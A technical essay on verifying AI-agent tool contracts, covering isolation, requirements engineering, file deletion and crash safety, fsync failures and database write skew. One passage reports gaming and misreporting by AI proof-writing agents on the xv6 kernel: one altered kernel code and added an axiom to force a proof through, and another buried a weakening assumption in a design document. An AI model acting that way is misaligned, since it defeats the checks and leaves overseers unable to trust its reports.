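Coverage and fidelity concern everything that can happen during an operation, including what the agent does on the side. On the face of it, then, one would have to check them again for every new agent. *Isolation* removes this dependence. The agent here means the language model, the code that drives it and every process they start. The assumption is that:

- nothing the agent does, apart from the calls that the runtime selects from its requests, changes the world, the contract state or a running routine;
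- a routine receives only the call's input from the agent, and that input is fixed when the call starts;
- what happens during a call depends on the current world and state, the routine and its input, and not on what the agent is computing.

Ciliberto and colleagues compare each run with a *reference execution*, in which the same routine runs on the same input with all of the agent's processes stopped, while the services and other people carry on as usual. Under isolation, anything that can happen with an agent present can also happen in a reference execution. To prove this, they delete the agent's steps from a run one at a time. None of these steps changed the world, the state or the routine, so the other steps can still happen. Establishing coverage and fidelity once, for reference executions, therefore establishes them for every agent, including a malicious one.

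Isolation is sufficient but not necessary, since an agent may keep direct access to a service if the models allow for everything the agent could do there. The models must also cover other people's actions, which count as outside changes even when the agent caused them, as when its permitted email persuades a colleague to forward a secret document.

Most agents run on a model provider's servers, which receive everything the agent reads. If the provider is not in Allowed, showing the agent the passport is already a disclosure, even when every tool call has a valid proof. Hiding the passport's contents from the agent avoids this.

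### Specifications, requirements and designations

The structure of this argument comes from requirements engineering, the study of what people need from a system before anyone builds it. The software engineers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave it a standard form in 1997, which Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula":

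```
domain knowledge,  specification   ⊢   requirement
```

The symbol means that the requirement follows logically from the other two. A requirement is a condition on the environment, as Jackson (1997) explains in *The meaning of requirements*. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement that an implementer can build from without knowing anything more about the environment. For an agent that handles customer files, the three parts might be:

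- *Requirement:* customer files reach nobody outside the company.
- *Specification:* the runtime sends a customer file only to addresses at the company's domain.
- *Domain knowledge:* mail to those addresses reaches only employees.

The runtime can check an address but not who opens the mail, so the specification has to be about addresses. Suppose one employee forwards all mail to a private account. The domain knowledge is then false and the requirement fails, although the runtime has met its specification in every run. In the framework above, C is the specification, Safe is the requirement, and the facts that support fidelity are domain knowledge.

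All three statements use words such as "reach" and "employee", and a logical derivation works whatever these words mean. Zave and Jackson tie them down with *designations*. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary based on their 1997 paper, defines a designation as an informal description of what a basic formal term means in the environment. A definition, by contrast, is formal and uses terms that already have a designation or a definition. For example:

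```
designation   received(r, d):   person r can open and read some part of document d
designation   employee(r):      person r has a current employment contract
definition    leaked(d):        for some r, received(r, d) and not employee(r)
```

A proof assistant can check proofs about `leaked`, but it can't determine whether somebody has received a document. People have to check that, and they will agree only if the designation is clear about awkward cases, such as an email in a spam folder or a contractor with a company address. Similarly, the abstraction function for the messages table defines `live` in terms of rows and `deleted_at`, but someone still has to specify which rows, on which server, at what time.

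A clear designation can also be applied to the wrong thing. Suppose a security test allows an agent to break into any host the testers have designated as simulated. If a misconfiguration has connected the test to the internet, some of those hosts are real, and an agent that keeps to the contract will break into other people's systems.

### Sensors and actuators

Designations say what the terms mean, but a program still has no direct access to an approval or a disclosure. It receives data about one and sends out data that should lead to the other. Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, make these two links explicit with four kinds of variable. Their paper is about systems with physical devices, but it also counts administrative information and the wishes of a user as environmental quantities. An agent that pays refunds therefore fits the scheme, if it may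 pay only after a manager's approval:

| Variable | In general | For refunds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitored | What the system should measure | Whether a manager has approved the refund |
| Input | What arrives in the computer | The `approved` field in the approval service's reply |
| Output | What leaves the computer | The runtime's request to the payment provider |
| Controlled | What the system should control | Whether the customer gets the money |

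Five relations connect them. IN describes the sensors and OUT the actuators. SOF is the behaviour of the software, NAT contains the constraints that nature and existing systems impose, and REQ contains the behaviour that people want. The software is acceptable if, for all values of the four variables:

```
IN(monitored, input)  and  SOF(input, output)
and  OUT(output, controlled)  and  NAT(monitored, controlled)

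    imply   REQ(monitored, controlled)
```

If the customer gets the refund, the runtime must have sent a request, because the provider pays only on request (OUT). The runtime sends a request only if the field is true (SOF, the only step about the code). The field is true only if a manager has approved the refund (IN). So a manager must have approved it.

Each variable is a function of time, which matters if a manager can withdraw an approval. The reply may then be correct when the service sends it but wrong by the time the runtime acts on it. A more accurate IN would relate the field to the approval's status at some moment within, say, the last minute, and REQ would have to allow for that delay.

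If IN is false, perhaps because a new release of the approval service sets the field to true by default, the left side of the implication is false and any software counts as acceptable. Parnas and Madey accept this because nobody can expect software to meet its requirements with a broken device. They suggest adding "fail-soft" specifications, which make weaker assumptions about the devices and give weaker guarantees. For example, the refund agent might also have to keep total payments below $1,000 a day whatever the field contains. A tool contract could include a second, weaker clause of this kind, so that one false assumption does not remove every guarantee.

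The paper also uses Hoare's abstraction function, but only for modules inside the software, where both sides of the commuting square are formal. At the edge of the computer, it uses IN and OUT instead. It treats natural language as unavoidable there for stating which physical quantity a variable stands for, and regards this as normal engineering practice.

### The objection of Smith and Fetzer

In October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of missiles coming from the Soviet Union. The radar signals were reflecting off the risen moon, a possibility the designers had not foreseen. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) thinks that proving the system's software correct would not have prevented the alarm, because the specification would have used the same model of the sky as the program, which left out the moon.

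Smith draws a model between a program and the world. Logic has a detailed theory of how programs and specifications relate to the model, but he writes that there was no theory of how the model relates to the world. A proof of correctness shows that two formal descriptions agree, so he proposes to call it a proof of "relative consistency".

The two descriptions can match each other and still not capture what people want. Smith imagines a program for finding two factors of a number, with a proof that their product is always the number. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The programmer excludes 1 from the specification, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Smith's program fails on adequacy, unlike the moon example, which was a failure of fidelity. Smith adds that a simulation can't expose a bad model because it is built from the same model. Likewise, a mock mail server that a developer writes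 from the contract will match the contract, whatever the real server does.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has since made the same point about consistency. In a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, she adds that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that deduction can verify algorithms, because they are logical structures, but not programs, which are causal models of those structures. He concluded that completely reliable verification of how programs perform is impossible even in theory. Fetzer's concern is the computer itself, which may overheat or have a faulty chip, rather than things outside it, like the moon in Smith's example.

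One quick reply to Fetzer comes from Ladkin (2019), who points out in the mailing-list post *Fetzer* that if the specification is equivalent to "true", every program meets it and the proof takes one step. This refutes the literal claim that verification is impossible, but the resulting guarantee has no content. Another quick reply, Hähnle's *Program and Code*, answers the charge of confusion by using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on a machine. A proof about a program is then valid, but whether the code behaves like the program remains open.

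Paulson (2025) gives a better reply in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Physics is full of theorems about mathematical models, and people use them to predict how planets move. Nobody can prove that the models are right. Newton's laws fail for electrons, yet those laws are accurate enough to land someone on the moon. By Fetzer's standard, engineering calculations would be worthless too. Paulson thinks the argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. For anyone else, each simplifying assumption "needs to be addressed somehow", though not necessarily by proof.

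### A list of conditions

Ciliberto and colleagues turn that idea into a procedure. They cite Smith for the point that a proof never relates a model to the world, and they don't try to refute it. They break fidelity and the other assumptions down into smaller conditions and record for each how the parties deal with it: by a proof, by making a named party responsible, by measures such as testing and monitoring, or by accepting the risk. For the passport, the list might include:

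| Condition | Treatment |
| --- | --- |
| The routine logs a disclosure before sending | Proof about the routine's code |
| Only the runtime can use the mail account | The runtime's operator is responsible |
| The mail provider delivers only to the given address | The provider is responsible, and someone sends regular test messages |
| The consulate doesn't pass the passport on | The family accepts the risk |

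On this account, nearly everything Smith claimed is true. The theorem adds that the list of six assumptions is complete in a limited sense. If they all hold, nothing else can make the world unsafe, as far as Safe expresses safety. For the station at Thule, one condition would have been that only missiles produce echoes of a certain kind. This was false in 1960 because the moon produced them too, though someone could have written the condition without thinking of the moon. Anyone who had to sign it would have had a reason to ask what else reflects radar, which is a much more specific question than whether the system is correct. No proof would have answered that question, so the open-ended worry remains, but it is now part of a named condition that someone is responsible for. Smith himself concedes that trying to prove a program correct forces people to make their model explicit and often uncovers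 errors.

The set of worlds is also a model. In the passport example, a world contains a set called `disclosed`, and whoever defined that set decided whether a glance over someone's shoulder counts as disclosure. Strictly speaking, even the theorem about world safety relates two formal objects. A designation, written in ordinary language, connects the model to the real world, and it can be checked only by observation.

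Making someone answerable for a condition doesn't make it true. If the mail provider agrees to pay damages for a misdirected passport, the family may get money, but the stranger still has the passport. Ciliberto and colleagues recognise this and ask for evidence as well as the commitment. Many providers won't commit to anything so specific for an ordinary customer, which leaves only testing or accepting the risk. A single unlogged disclosure is also enough to make ρ false. Fidelity then guarantees nothing about the steps that follow, because it only preserves a correspondence that already holds.

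Some evidence suggests that sorting the conditions this way directs attention to the right places. The seL4 researcher Gerwin Klein told Paulson that his team still tests several things in the verified kernel, including code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations the proof doesn't cover, whether the interface is what people intended, timing, and integration with other software. Paulson also reports that researchers found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, a verified C compiler, and concludes that bugs don't seem to turn up in verified code. This supports the use of proofs, but it also fits Leveson's view that the danger lies in the requirements.

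Testing also has limits, since it reveals little about conditions that nobody tried. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it, a fault that a short test drive would probably miss. Tests of agent tools can also go out of date, because a mail provider can change its software overnight without telling anyone.

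## File systems: what "file deleted" means on a real disk

A file system is easier to examine than a third-party mail service because its interface has a public standard, researchers have tested dozens of real file systems against a formal model, and a few file systems have machine-checked proofs. Even so, `delete_file` can satisfy its contract while leaving every byte of the file readable, and the file can reappear after a power failure.

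### Names, inodes and blocks

Until now `files` has been a set of paths. Contracts for writing files also need the contents, so the abstract state becomes a tree of folders that gives the contents at each path, such as "Q3 figures" at report.txt.

A Unix-like system keeps file data in numbered *disk blocks*, and a small record called an *inode* lists the blocks that belong to one file. An inode has a number but no name. Names are stored in directories, where each *directory entry* pairs a name with an inode number. The inode also holds a *link count*, the number of directory entries that point to it. The system keeps some state only in memory. Running programs read and write files through *open descriptors*, and *caches* hold copies of blocks that may be newer than those on disk.

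The abstraction function follows directory entries along a path from the root directory to an inode, then reads the inode's blocks, using the cached copy of a block if there is one. The representation invariant requires, among other things, that every entry points to an inode in use, that each inode's link count matches the number of entries pointing to it, and that no block in a file is listed as free.

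A user can give an inode a second name, known as a hard link. Suppose report.txt and archive/q3.txt both lead to inode 12. The tree then shows the same contents in two places, although the disk holds them once. This is harmless for deletion but not for writing:

```
write_file(path, text)
  postcondition   files′ = files with text at path
```

A write to archive/q3.txt also changes what is at report.txt, so a correct kernel violates this contract. A runtime that records contents by path will also have a stale entry for the other name. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6 OS kernel*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) avoid the problem with an abstract state that maps inode numbers to files and directories, where a directory maps names to inode numbers. If the state were a tree, they point out, every write would have to find and update all of the file's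 names.

### Three readings of "deleted"

Someone who asks an agent to delete report.txt may want the name gone, the contents out of everyone's reach, or the data destroyed. Each wish needs its own abstraction function:

```
name absent            α(c) = the paths that lead to an inode

contents unreachable   α(c) = the inodes that a path or an open
                              descriptor leads to

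bytes unrecoverable    α(c) = the contents that somebody could reconstruct
                              from the disk, including its free blocks
```

The postcondition is that report.txt, inode 12 or "Q3 figures" is no longer in the set. (Systems reuse inode numbers, so "inode 12" here means the file that it holds now.) The three come apart if we delete both names while a backup program is reading the file:

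| Event | Link count | Name report.txt absent | Contents unreachable | Bytes unrecoverable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2 | No | No | No |
| The agent deletes report.txt | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| The backup program opens archive/q3.txt, then the agent deletes that name | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| The backup program closes the file | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other files overwrite the blocks | – | Yes | Yes | Only if no other copy exists |

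On such systems, `delete_file` calls `unlink`, a function defined in POSIX, the standard for Unix-like interfaces. According to The Open Group's *unlink*, the call removes the directory entry and lowers the file's link count. When the count reaches zero and no process has the file open, the system frees the space and the file is no longer accessible. If a process still has the file open, the name disappears before the call returns, but the contents remain until the process closes the file. If the path names a symbolic link, a small file that points to another path, `unlink` removes only the link.

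POSIX therefore supports the first reading after every successful call. It supports the second only if the agent removed the last name and no process had the file open. A tool can check the link count, but another program may add a name or open the file between the check and the call. POSIX never supports the third reading, because freeing a block only lets the system reuse it.

Old data in free blocks can also resurface by accident. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's slides *Verifying a high-performance crash-safe file system using a tree* mention a bug in ext4, a widely used Linux file system, where two optimisations together could leak data from one file into another after a crash. The bug took six years to discover. An agent that has to destroy a password can't rely on `unlink`. Overwriting the file first is not always enough either, because many file systems and solid-state drives write new data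 elsewhere and leave the old data in place.

### Testing real file systems

All this assumes that file systems follow POSIX. *SibylFS* (Ridge, Sheets and colleagues, 2015) tested this assumption with a formal model of about 6,000 lines, written as a transition system with variants for POSIX, Linux, OS X and FreeBSD. Its checker reads a recorded sequence of calls and replies, and after each one computes every abstract state the file system could be in. If no state is left, the model does not allow that behaviour.

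They ran 21,070 test scripts on more than 40 configurations. On Linux 3.19 with ext2, ext3 or ext4, the Linux variant accepted all but 9 of the recorded sequences, and most of those 9 came from the restricted directory in which the tests ran. Permissions aside, most systems behaved very similarly for successful calls on simple paths by a single process, which helps a contract like the one for `delete_file`.

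Failures vary more across platforms. If a program calls `unlink` on a directory, Linux returns a different error code from the one POSIX specifies, so a runtime that sorts failures by code needs a contract for each platform. POSIX also requires a call that returns an error to leave the file system unchanged, but on FreeBSD, one way of opening a symbolic link returned an error after replacing the link with a new file. In that case, ToolGate's rule of keeping the old record after a rejected reply would leave the record wrong.

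The Linux overlay file system posixovl failed to lower the link count after some renames. Ridge and colleagues wrote a program that repeatedly created 64 MB files with hard links and deleted them by renaming. The file system ended up with no files and no free space, even after they unmounted it and mounted it again. The names were gone, which satisfies the first reading, but the system never freed the blocks.

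The model also shows that read-back, which checks a call's postcondition by querying the system afterwards, depends on timing. If a program starts listing a directory and another process then deletes an entry, the listing may still include that entry. A tool that checks a deletion therefore has to open the directory after the deletion.

SibylFS leaves out crashes, hardware errors and everything about the storage medium, and its test scripts do not make calls race inside the kernel. Ridge and colleagues suggest, as future work, an executable abstraction function, which is a program that reads a disk volume and calculates the model state it represents. Testers could then check both the replies and the disk against the model after each step.

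### Power failures

When `unlink` returns, the change may exist only in memory. The operating system writes it to disk later, or when a program calls `fsync`, which is supposed to return only once the changes to a given file or directory are on disk. To describe this, the abstract state needs a second tree, `durable`, which is the tree that a restart would produce if the power failed now.

| Event | `files` | `durable` | `sent` |
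| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | {report.txt} | {report.txt} | none |
| The agent deletes report.txt | {} | {report.txt} | none |
| The agent emails Ana that the file is gone | {} | {report.txt} | one message |
| The power fails and the machine restarts | {report.txt} | {report.txt} | one message |

Both tools worked correctly, but the power failure undid the deletion that was reported to Ana. The original contracts imply that the file is absent at the end, because their model has no step for a power failure. The model is therefore not an over-approximation of a machine that can lose power. With that step added (files′ = durable), the proof succeeds only if the agent makes the deletion durable before it writes to Ana.

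A failure in the middle of a call is worse. Deleting a file's only name changes at least two blocks, one with the directory entry and one with the inode. If the system writes them in place without further protection, any combination may survive:

| What reached the disk | Entry | Link count | After the restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither block | Present | 1 | The file exists |
| The directory block only | Absent | 1 | The file has no name but still takes up space |
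| The inode block only | Present | 0 | The name leads to an inode that counts as free |
| Both blocks | Absent | 0 | The file is gone |

The states in the two middle rows violate the representation invariant. Many file systems prevent them with a *write-ahead log*. They first write the new blocks to a separate area, then write a short commit record, and only then copy the blocks into place. After a crash, a recovery procedure finishes the copying if it finds the commit record and otherwise ignores the log.

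### Crash Hoare logic and crash refinement

To prove that this works, one has to specify what is on the disk at every moment when the power might fail. An ordinary Hoare triple can't express this because its postcondition covers only calls that finish. Chen, Ziegler and colleagues (2015), in *Using Crash Hoare Logic for Certifying the FSCQ File System*, add a *crash condition*, which must be true at every intermediate point, and a recovery procedure. For a deletion, the specification looks roughly like this:

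```
precondition              tree = t
if the call returns       tree = t without path
if the power fails and
recovery then finishes    tree = t,   or   tree = t without path
```

The crash condition allows for disks where the log is half written or some blocks are already in place. The proof shows that recovery turns every such disk into one of the two trees. The power can also fail during recovery, so recovery needs its own crash condition, and it must be able to restart from any disk that satisfies that condition. By induction, the result then holds for any number of crashes in a row.

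The disk may also reorder writes, so for each block the model keeps the latest value and any older values that could still be there after a crash. It drops the older values once the file system forces the writes out with a barrier. The logic describes the same disk at several levels, as blocks, files and a directory tree, so the proof in effect stacks several abstraction functions.

FSCQ was the first file system with a machine-checked proof that its implementation meets a specification that includes crashes. The proof rules out bugs such as missing barriers and failure to zero directory blocks. FSCQ can run ordinary Unix applications, but the specifications and proofs took Chen and colleagues much more work than the code.

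*Push-Button Verification of File Systems via Crash Refinement* (Sigurbjarnarson, Bornholt et al., 2016) presents Yggdrasil, a toolkit that verifies file systems without requiring the programmer to write proofs. The programmer supplies a specification, an implementation, and invariants that determine whether a disk image is consistent (UNSAT, *Yggdrasil* project page). An automated solver then either confirms that the three agree or returns a counterexample.

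*Crash refinement* is the relation that the solver checks. A crash schedule records when the power fails and which pending writes have reached the disk by then. Simplified, the condition is:

```
whenever the tree t describes the disk c:

    for every crash schedule of the implementation
    there is a crash schedule of the specification such that

        the specification's tree afterwards describes
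        the implementation's disk after recovery
```

A run without a crash must also give matching results. This is the commuting square again, with the crash as an extra input on both sides. In the specification, a crash can happen only before or after the whole deletion, so an implementation that can end up in either of the table's two middle rows fails the check. Crash refinement also works in layers, like the refinement steps for seL4. The solver can check a log against a model of the disk, then check inodes against the log's specification without rechecking individual log writes. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues used crash refinement to verify Yxv6, a file system similar to ext3, for both normal behaviour and crashes.

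These proofs assume a model of the disk. Kaashoek and Zeldovich note that most verified file systems leave out the disk driver and assume that the disk has a simple interface and writes each sector either completely or not at all. Caching is another difficulty. KIV's *Flashix* project page, which describes a verified file system for flash memory, includes an abstraction relation for the cache layer and reports a proof that the cache works correctly, but lists crash safety with delayed writes as future work.

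### xv6 and its AI-written proofs

Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified a file system inside a complete operating system kernel. Their verification covers the disk driver, several processors running at once, and crashes. The kernel, xv6, is a teaching system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. AI agents running in Claude Code wrote the proofs, which come to about 1.6 million lines including generated files. The project took 102 days, and the two researchers typed 6,058 prompts with a median length of 13 words.

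The proof uses two views of the disk that correspond to `files` and `durable`. The first changes as soon as a system call passes its blocks to the log, and the second changes to match when the commit record reaches the disk. The record fits into a single sector, so a crash leaves either the old record or the new one. During a deletion, xv6 removes the directory entry before it lowers the link count, which makes the first view briefly inconsistent. The proof must therefore also show that a commit waits until all calls in progress have finished.

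The agents were good at writing proofs but chose poor abstractions for their specifications. At first, they specified every file system function in terms of the contents of raw disk blocks. These specifications were long, broke whenever a detail changed, and became too complex for the agents to finish the proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich forced the agents to introduce abstract state for inodes, directories and the file system tree, after which they succeeded.

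Crashes led to the same problem. The agents found invariants that kept the kernel from panicking, such as bounds on link counts, but these did not connect blocks to files and directories. Every system call then needed its own argument about what log recovery would do to its bytes. The researchers had to ask for invariants that relate blocks to files and impose a boundary at the log. Above that boundary, a commit is a single step from one disk state to the next.

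An earlier version of the crash theorem was also nearly worthless, because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk image instead of the disk as the crash had left it. A proof checker had accepted this version because the proof was valid. An agent had written the assumption down in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the projects were finished. They later corrected the theorem.

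The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program. Two of the kernel bugs affect the correspondence directly:

- When a write failed halfway, xv6 returned an error but left the partly changed block in the cache without logging it. Reads returned the new data until the cache reused the space, and the old data after that. The contents of the file changed with no call to explain it, and an early read-back would have recorded data that never reached the disk.
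- If one process deleted a file while another created one, an inode could end up in use with no name and no open descriptor, and its space stayed lost until the next restart. An agent that could not complete the proof at this point first changed the kernel's code and on another attempt added an axiom. The researchers caught both.

The final theorem doesn't cover every meaning of "deleted". The abstract state omits files that have no name but are still open, so a proof about a program can't show whether a file without a name is still open or its space is free. The theorem also doesn't cover calls that never return or information leaks between processes.

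### When `fsync` fails

Making the deletion durable before emailing Ana relies on `fsync`, which can itself fail. Despair Labs' *fsync() after open() is an elaborate no-op* (2025) points out that the definition of the call leaves open what state the data is in after an error. It is tempting to try again, but Rebello, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?*, found that this can give a false result on all three Linux file systems they studied (ext4, XFS and Btrfs):

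1. A program writes to a file. The kernel changes the page in its cache and marks it as dirty, meaning newer than the disk.
2. The program calls `fsync`, the disk reports an error, and `fsync` returns an error.
3. The kernel marks the page as clean anyway.
4. The program calls `fsync` again. There is nothing dirty left to write, so the call can succeed although the data never reached the disk.

The cached page may still hold the new data, in which case a read-back also succeeds. A runtime should therefore record the durable contents as unknown after an error. A later success should not change that record unless the program has written the data again.

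Rebello and colleagues also tested five applications, including PostgreSQL, SQLite, Redis and LMDB. None of their various strategies for handling failures was sufficient, and the applications could lose or corrupt data. A poster on the mailing list of OpenLDAP, the project LMDB comes from, disputes part of this, arguing that the simulated faults were unrealistic and that the LMDB test was invalid because LMDB writes a single page synchronously in that case. That objection concerns how applications behave under particular faults and doesn't affect the finding about clean pages. In response to the problem, PostgreSQL now shuts down after a failed `fsync` and recovers from its log. According to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors*, developers made similar changes to the storage engines of MySQL and MongoDB.

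On some systems, even a first success from `fsync` does not prove that the data is on disk. On the OpenZFS file system, `fsync` never returns an error, and if the hardware fails, it waits, possibly forever. Despair Labs' *Why fsync() on OpenZFS can’t fail (and what happens when it does)* (2024) describes rare cases in which the storage comes back into service and `fsync` returns success, but the data is not on disk. The contract "after success, durable′ = files" is therefore part of the trusted base, along with the disk's own behaviour.

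### The Gemini CLI file loss

An agent can also lose files while the disk and the file system work normally. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. According to Slashdot, he asked it to move the files from his earlier coding experiments into a new folder, "anuraag_xyz project", and then could not find the folder. His account, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, quotes the agent's explanation that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the moves that followed as successful. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the moves overwrote all but one of the files.

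On Windows, which Gupta was using, moving a file to a destination that doesn't exist renames the file to that destination. With three files and a folder called `new`, the loss looks like this:

| Command | What the agent believed | On the disk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create folder `new` (fails) | `new` is an empty folder | There is no `new` |
| Move a.txt to `new` | `new` contains a.txt | `new` is a file with the contents of a.txt |
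| Move b.txt to `new` | `new` contains a.txt and b.txt | `new` is a file with the contents of b.txt |
| Move c.txt to `new` | `new` contains all three | `new` is a file with the contents of c.txt |

Fidelity was the first condition to fail. After the first command, the agent's picture of the disk included a folder that did not exist. The contract for moving a file into a folder has the precondition that the folder exists, so it guaranteed nothing about any of the moves. The move command itself behaved normally. Adequacy held, because if the disk had matched the agent's picture, Gupta would have had what he asked for.

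A read-only check for the folder before the first move would have prevented the loss. The agent may not have been able to run one, since it also told Gupta that its security constraints kept it from searching outside the project directory. If so, it could make changes in a place that it could not inspect. Even without a check, moving a.txt to `new\a.txt` instead of `new` would have been safer, because that command fails with an error if the folder is missing and leaves a.txt where it was.

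## Databases: concurrent transactions, isolation levels and replicas

With a database, the abstraction function can be an ordinary query. Suppose a company keeps its emergency rota in a table `staff`, with a name, an office and a true-or-false column `on_call` for each person. A *view* is a query that the database stores under a name, and this one computes the abstract state `oncall`:

```
CREATE VIEW oncall AS
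  SELECT name FROM staff WHERE on_call AND office = 'London'
```

A tool that takes people off the rota can then test its own postcondition by reading the view before and after the change:

```
leave_rota(person)
  precondition    person ∈ oncall
  postcondition   oncall′ = oncall without person
```

The tool can do this before the change becomes permanent by using a *transaction*, a group of reads and writes that the database carries out completely or not at all. The tool starts a transaction, reads the view, changes the row, reads the view again, and then either commits the transaction or rolls it back. Rolling back undoes the change, whereas ToolGate could only discard the reply of a tool that had already acted.

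### What the view leaves out

Suppose the tool removes Ana with this statement:

```
UPDATE staff SET on_call = false WHERE name = 'Ana'
```

Another Ana works in Paris, and the statement also removes her from the Paris rota. The London view goes from {Ana, Ben} to {Ben}, so the check succeeds. Some databases also use permissions to limit which rows an account can see, so the same query returns fewer rows to an agent than to an administrator.

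Databases also make changes that the statement doesn't mention. With a *cascading delete*, removing a row also removes the rows in other tables that refer to it. If a tool deletes Ana's row from `staff` because she is leaving the company, the database may also delete the records of the incidents she handled. A *trigger* is a procedure that the database runs whenever a certain kind of change happens. A trigger on `staff` might add a row to a table of outgoing messages, which a mail program then sends. Neither the deletion of the incident records nor the outgoing message is visible in `oncall`.

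The `clean_up` tool that deleted backups had the same problem, but it is easier to deal with here because the database's schema lists the triggers and cascades. Whoever writes the contract can look them up and add a clause such as incidents′ = incidents. The schema isn't always reliable, though. In 2019, Jepsen, a consultancy that tests databases, reported that TiDB accepted foreign-key constraints, which require every reference to point to an existing row, but did not enforce them. Query results can also be wrong. In 2025, Jepsen found that TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, omitted results from queries with several conditions. Its makers have since fixed the fault.

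### Serializability and linearizability

The check before and after the update assumes that nobody else changes the rota in between. If a colleague adds Carl at that moment, the tool may compare {Ana, Ben} with {Ben, Carl} and roll back a correct removal. A busy database runs many transactions at once, some half finished and some reading older versions of rows, so there may not be a single current state for α to describe.

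The usual answer is to require that the results be the same as if the operations had happened one at a time. Herlihy and Wing (1990), in *Linearizability*, compare the main conditions of this kind:

- An execution is *serializable* if it is equivalent to one in which the transactions ran one after another.
- It is *strictly serializable* if that order also respects real time, so that a transaction that finished before another began comes first.
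- An object is *linearizable* if each operation on it appears to take effect instantaneously at some point between the call and the response.

They treat linearizability as the special case of strict serializability in which every transaction is one operation on one object.

Each condition restores a sequence of abstract states to which pre- and postconditions can apply. *Abstraction for Concurrent Objects*, by Filipović, O'Hearn and colleagues, characterises linearizability as observational refinement, meaning refinement defined by what programs using the object can observe.

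Under plain serializability, the equivalent serial order need not match the real-time order of the transactions. An agent could remove Ana from the rota, receive a success reply, and still find her there in a new transaction, as if the read had come before the removal. A read-back is conclusive only if the database is strictly serializable.

### Abstraction functions for concurrent objects

Hoare's method lets the representation invariant be false in the middle of an operation, but a concurrent system may always have some operation in progress. Herlihy and Wing therefore require the invariant to hold after every small step and the abstraction function to be defined throughout.

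Even then, a function that gives a single abstract state may not exist. Their example is a queue in an array, which could be a list of jobs for agents. To add a job, a process reserves the next free slot and writes the job into it. To take a job, a process checks the slots in order, starting from slot 1, and takes the first job it finds. Suppose agent A reserves slot 1 for job X, and before A writes anything, agent B reserves slot 2, writes job Y and gets its reply.

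Y must be in the queue at this point, because B's call has finished. A's call hasn't, so the array could stand for [Y], [Y, X] or [X, Y]. Each of these can turn out to be wrong:

1. If agent C takes a job now, it gets Y. So X wasn't ahead of Y, which rules out [X, Y].
2. If A first writes X into slot 1 and C then takes a job, C gets X. But starting from [Y] or [Y, X], X would have to be behind Y.

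Either outcome is acceptable, since A and B added their jobs at the same time. The array doesn't yet determine which one will happen.

Herlihy and Wing's solution is an abstraction function that gives a set of abstract states. While slot 1 is empty, the set contains only [Y]. Once A has written X, it contains both [X, Y] and [Y, X]. The proof has to show that each queue in the set is one that some permissible order of the calls so far would produce, and [X, Y] passes because the two calls overlapped. The same device worked for the queued email, where the runtime stored all outcomes that were still possible. For agents, the example means that a runtime can't infer the order of the queue from the order of the replies, because B got its reply first and X may still be ahead. (Atomic objects, which fault-tolerant distributed systems use, need a different extension, as Wing (1992) notes in *Revisiting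 Abstraction Functions For Reasoning About Concurrency*.)

### Write skew: two agents and an empty rota

Serializability reduces performance, so databases offer weaker *isolation levels*, which differ in how much concurrent transactions may affect each other. Under *snapshot isolation*, each transaction reads from a snapshot of the committed data and sees its own changes on top. It cannot commit if another transaction has, since the snapshot, changed a row that it also writes.

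Suppose the company decides that somebody must always be on call. The contract for `leave_rota` gets a second precondition, that `oncall` has at least two members. Ana and Ben are on call, both want the evening off, and each has an agent.

| Step | Ana's agent | Ben's agent | Committed rota |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reads {Ana, Ben} | Reads {Ana, Ben} | {Ana, Ben} |
| 2 | Removes Ana, reads {Ben} | Removes Ben, reads {Ana} | {Ana, Ben} |
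| 3 | Commits | | {Ben} |
| 4 | | Commits | { } |

Both agents found the precondition true, and each successfully checked the postcondition against its own snapshot. The database reported no conflict because they changed different rows, but the rota is now empty. This anomaly is called *write skew*. Together, the two transactions break a rule that neither could have broken alone.

Write skew is easy to reproduce. *TOKI* (2026), which describes a long-term memory system for agents, includes 30 runs with two concurrent writers at each isolation level of PostgreSQL 17.10. Write skew happened every time at "read committed" and "repeatable read" (PostgreSQL's name for snapshot isolation). It never happened at "serializable", where the database aborted one of the two writers.

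The abort is unavoidable because each transaction reads what the other is about to write, and no serializable execution lets both finish. Herlihy and Wing give an example with the same pattern. The contract therefore has to include "aborted" as a possible outcome, and an agent that gets this reply must read the rota again before it retries, because repeating only the write would bring the problem back. In 2019, TiDB had automatic retries that repeated only the writes, and Jepsen found that they led to lost updates by default.

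Making the transactions write to the same row also prevents write skew under snapshot isolation. If the database stores the number of people on call in its own row and every removal has to lower it, Ben's agent can't commit in step 4.

Making each database serializable doesn't protect the rota if Ana's status is in one database and Ben's is in another. In Ana's database, Ben's agent must come first, because it read that she was on call. In Ben's database, Ana's agent must come first, because it read that he was on call. Each database has a valid order, but no single order works for both. In Herlihy and Wing's terms, serializability is not a *local* property. Linearizability is local, so single reads and writes remain linearizable across the two databases, but the rota rule involves more than one read or write.

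A similar gap occurs when an agent checks and acts in separate calls. It calls `list_on_call`, the language model processes the reply for a minute, and then the agent calls `leave_rota`. If each call is its own transaction, even a strictly serializable database allows two listings followed by two removals. The transaction that removes someone must therefore also check that two people are on call.

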